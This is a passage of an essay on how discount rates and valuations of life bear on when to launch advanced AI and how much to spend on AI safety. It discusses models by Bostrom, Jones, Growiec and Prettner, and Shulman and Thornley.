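In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but he thinks its implications are worth working out because it may be part of a more plausible view. He added that governments do far more for their present citizens than for people who might live thousands of years from now, and that his earlier papers, which took the impersonal view, were even further than this one from how governments behave.

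That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the result changes a great deal if people care even moderately about the future of humanity. In the example with no discounting and a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, suppose people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make human survival more likely. By Bostrom's formula, they could wait about 11 years instead of 8 months, and the risk at launch would drop from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. Their life expectancy would still be about a thousand years.

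Bostrom's formula also gives the same result for a 50 per cent chance that everyone dies as for the certainty that half of all people die. He notes that the risk can stand for the expected share of people killed. Jones's model does the same, though he remarks that many people would not treat the two alike. Parfit, for one, would have considered the certain death of half of all people much less bad, because the survivors could carry on.

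Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. No discount rate can settle the question of consent, because it could be wrong for a few companies to take a gamble on everyone's behalf even if it improved everyone's life expectancy.

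### Paying for safety

Deciding to spend money on making AI safer is much easier than choosing a launch date. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value preventing a death. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of national income per head. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of a year's income in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3 per cent of people.

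Jones's main example assumes a one-time 1 per cent risk of extinction from AI, ten years from now. Safety spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's national income would remove a quarter of it. With no weight on future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of national income on safety every year for the decade.

The discount rate affects how much to spend on reducing the risk less than one might expect. Jones discounts at 1 per cent a year. If we keep his value of a life and solve his equation at other rates, the best share of national income to spend is about 17 per cent with no discounting, 14 per cent at a discount rate of 3 per cent, and 9 per cent at a rate of 7 per cent. All of these are enormous sums, because the people who would benefit are alive now and the disaster would be only ten years away.

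How effectively the money reduces the risk matters more. Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions about the danger, the value of life and the effect of spending. The best share to spend averaged 8.1 per cent, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was very small or spending could do little to reduce it. Giving future generations modest weight raised the average to 18.4 per cent. The weakest part of the argument is that nobody has measured how much safety a given budget buys.

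Growiec and Prettner also conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and their conclusion holds for a range of discount rates. They find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to avoid even a small risk of doom, and might refuse to build transformative AI if nobody could remove the risk. The main exception is when wellbeing can rise without limit as people get richer, as in Jones's model with η at 1. A planner might then build it despite the risk, but would still pay a lot to reduce that risk.

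In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use the US government's ordinary methods to evaluate a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. The package would cost at most $400 billion over ten years. They judge that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average.

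At $7 million a life, the low end of the official range, this is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discount as if all the benefits came at the end of the decade, at 7 per cent a year, the highest rate they take from official guidance. The value falls to $646 billion, still well above the cost. If we count only Americans alive today, it falls to $517 billion. The package's costs would exceed its benefits only at a discount rate above about 12 per cent, or 10 per cent if we count only Americans alive today.

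These are rates for discounting money, which suit this calculation because it estimates only what present-day Americans would pay to slightly reduce their risk of dying within ten years.

Most of the package would go on preventing pandemics, and AI safety would get at most about $10 billion. By the same figures, the AI safety spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. The estimate that the whole package would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points is a judgement, but even at a 7 per cent discount rate, the benefits would exceed the costs unless that estimate were too high by more than a third.

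Shulman and Thornley think campaigners should ask governments for this kind of policy rather than one that gives overwhelming weight to future generations. The second kind could justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, and voters would not accept it. They expect the ordinary kind to achieve almost as much safety.

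The discount rate still matters for measures that do little for people alive now, such as refuges designed to help civilisation recover. Suppose a refuge raises humanity's chance of surviving by one in a million and life stays as good as it is today. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the refuge is worth about 50 minutes of everyone's present wellbeing. It is worth a thousand years of that wellbeing if we don't discount and count the next billion years. Shulman and Thornley think governments should build such refuges when people today are willing to pay for them. People may be willing to do so for the sake of their descendants, whatever rate the Treasury uses.
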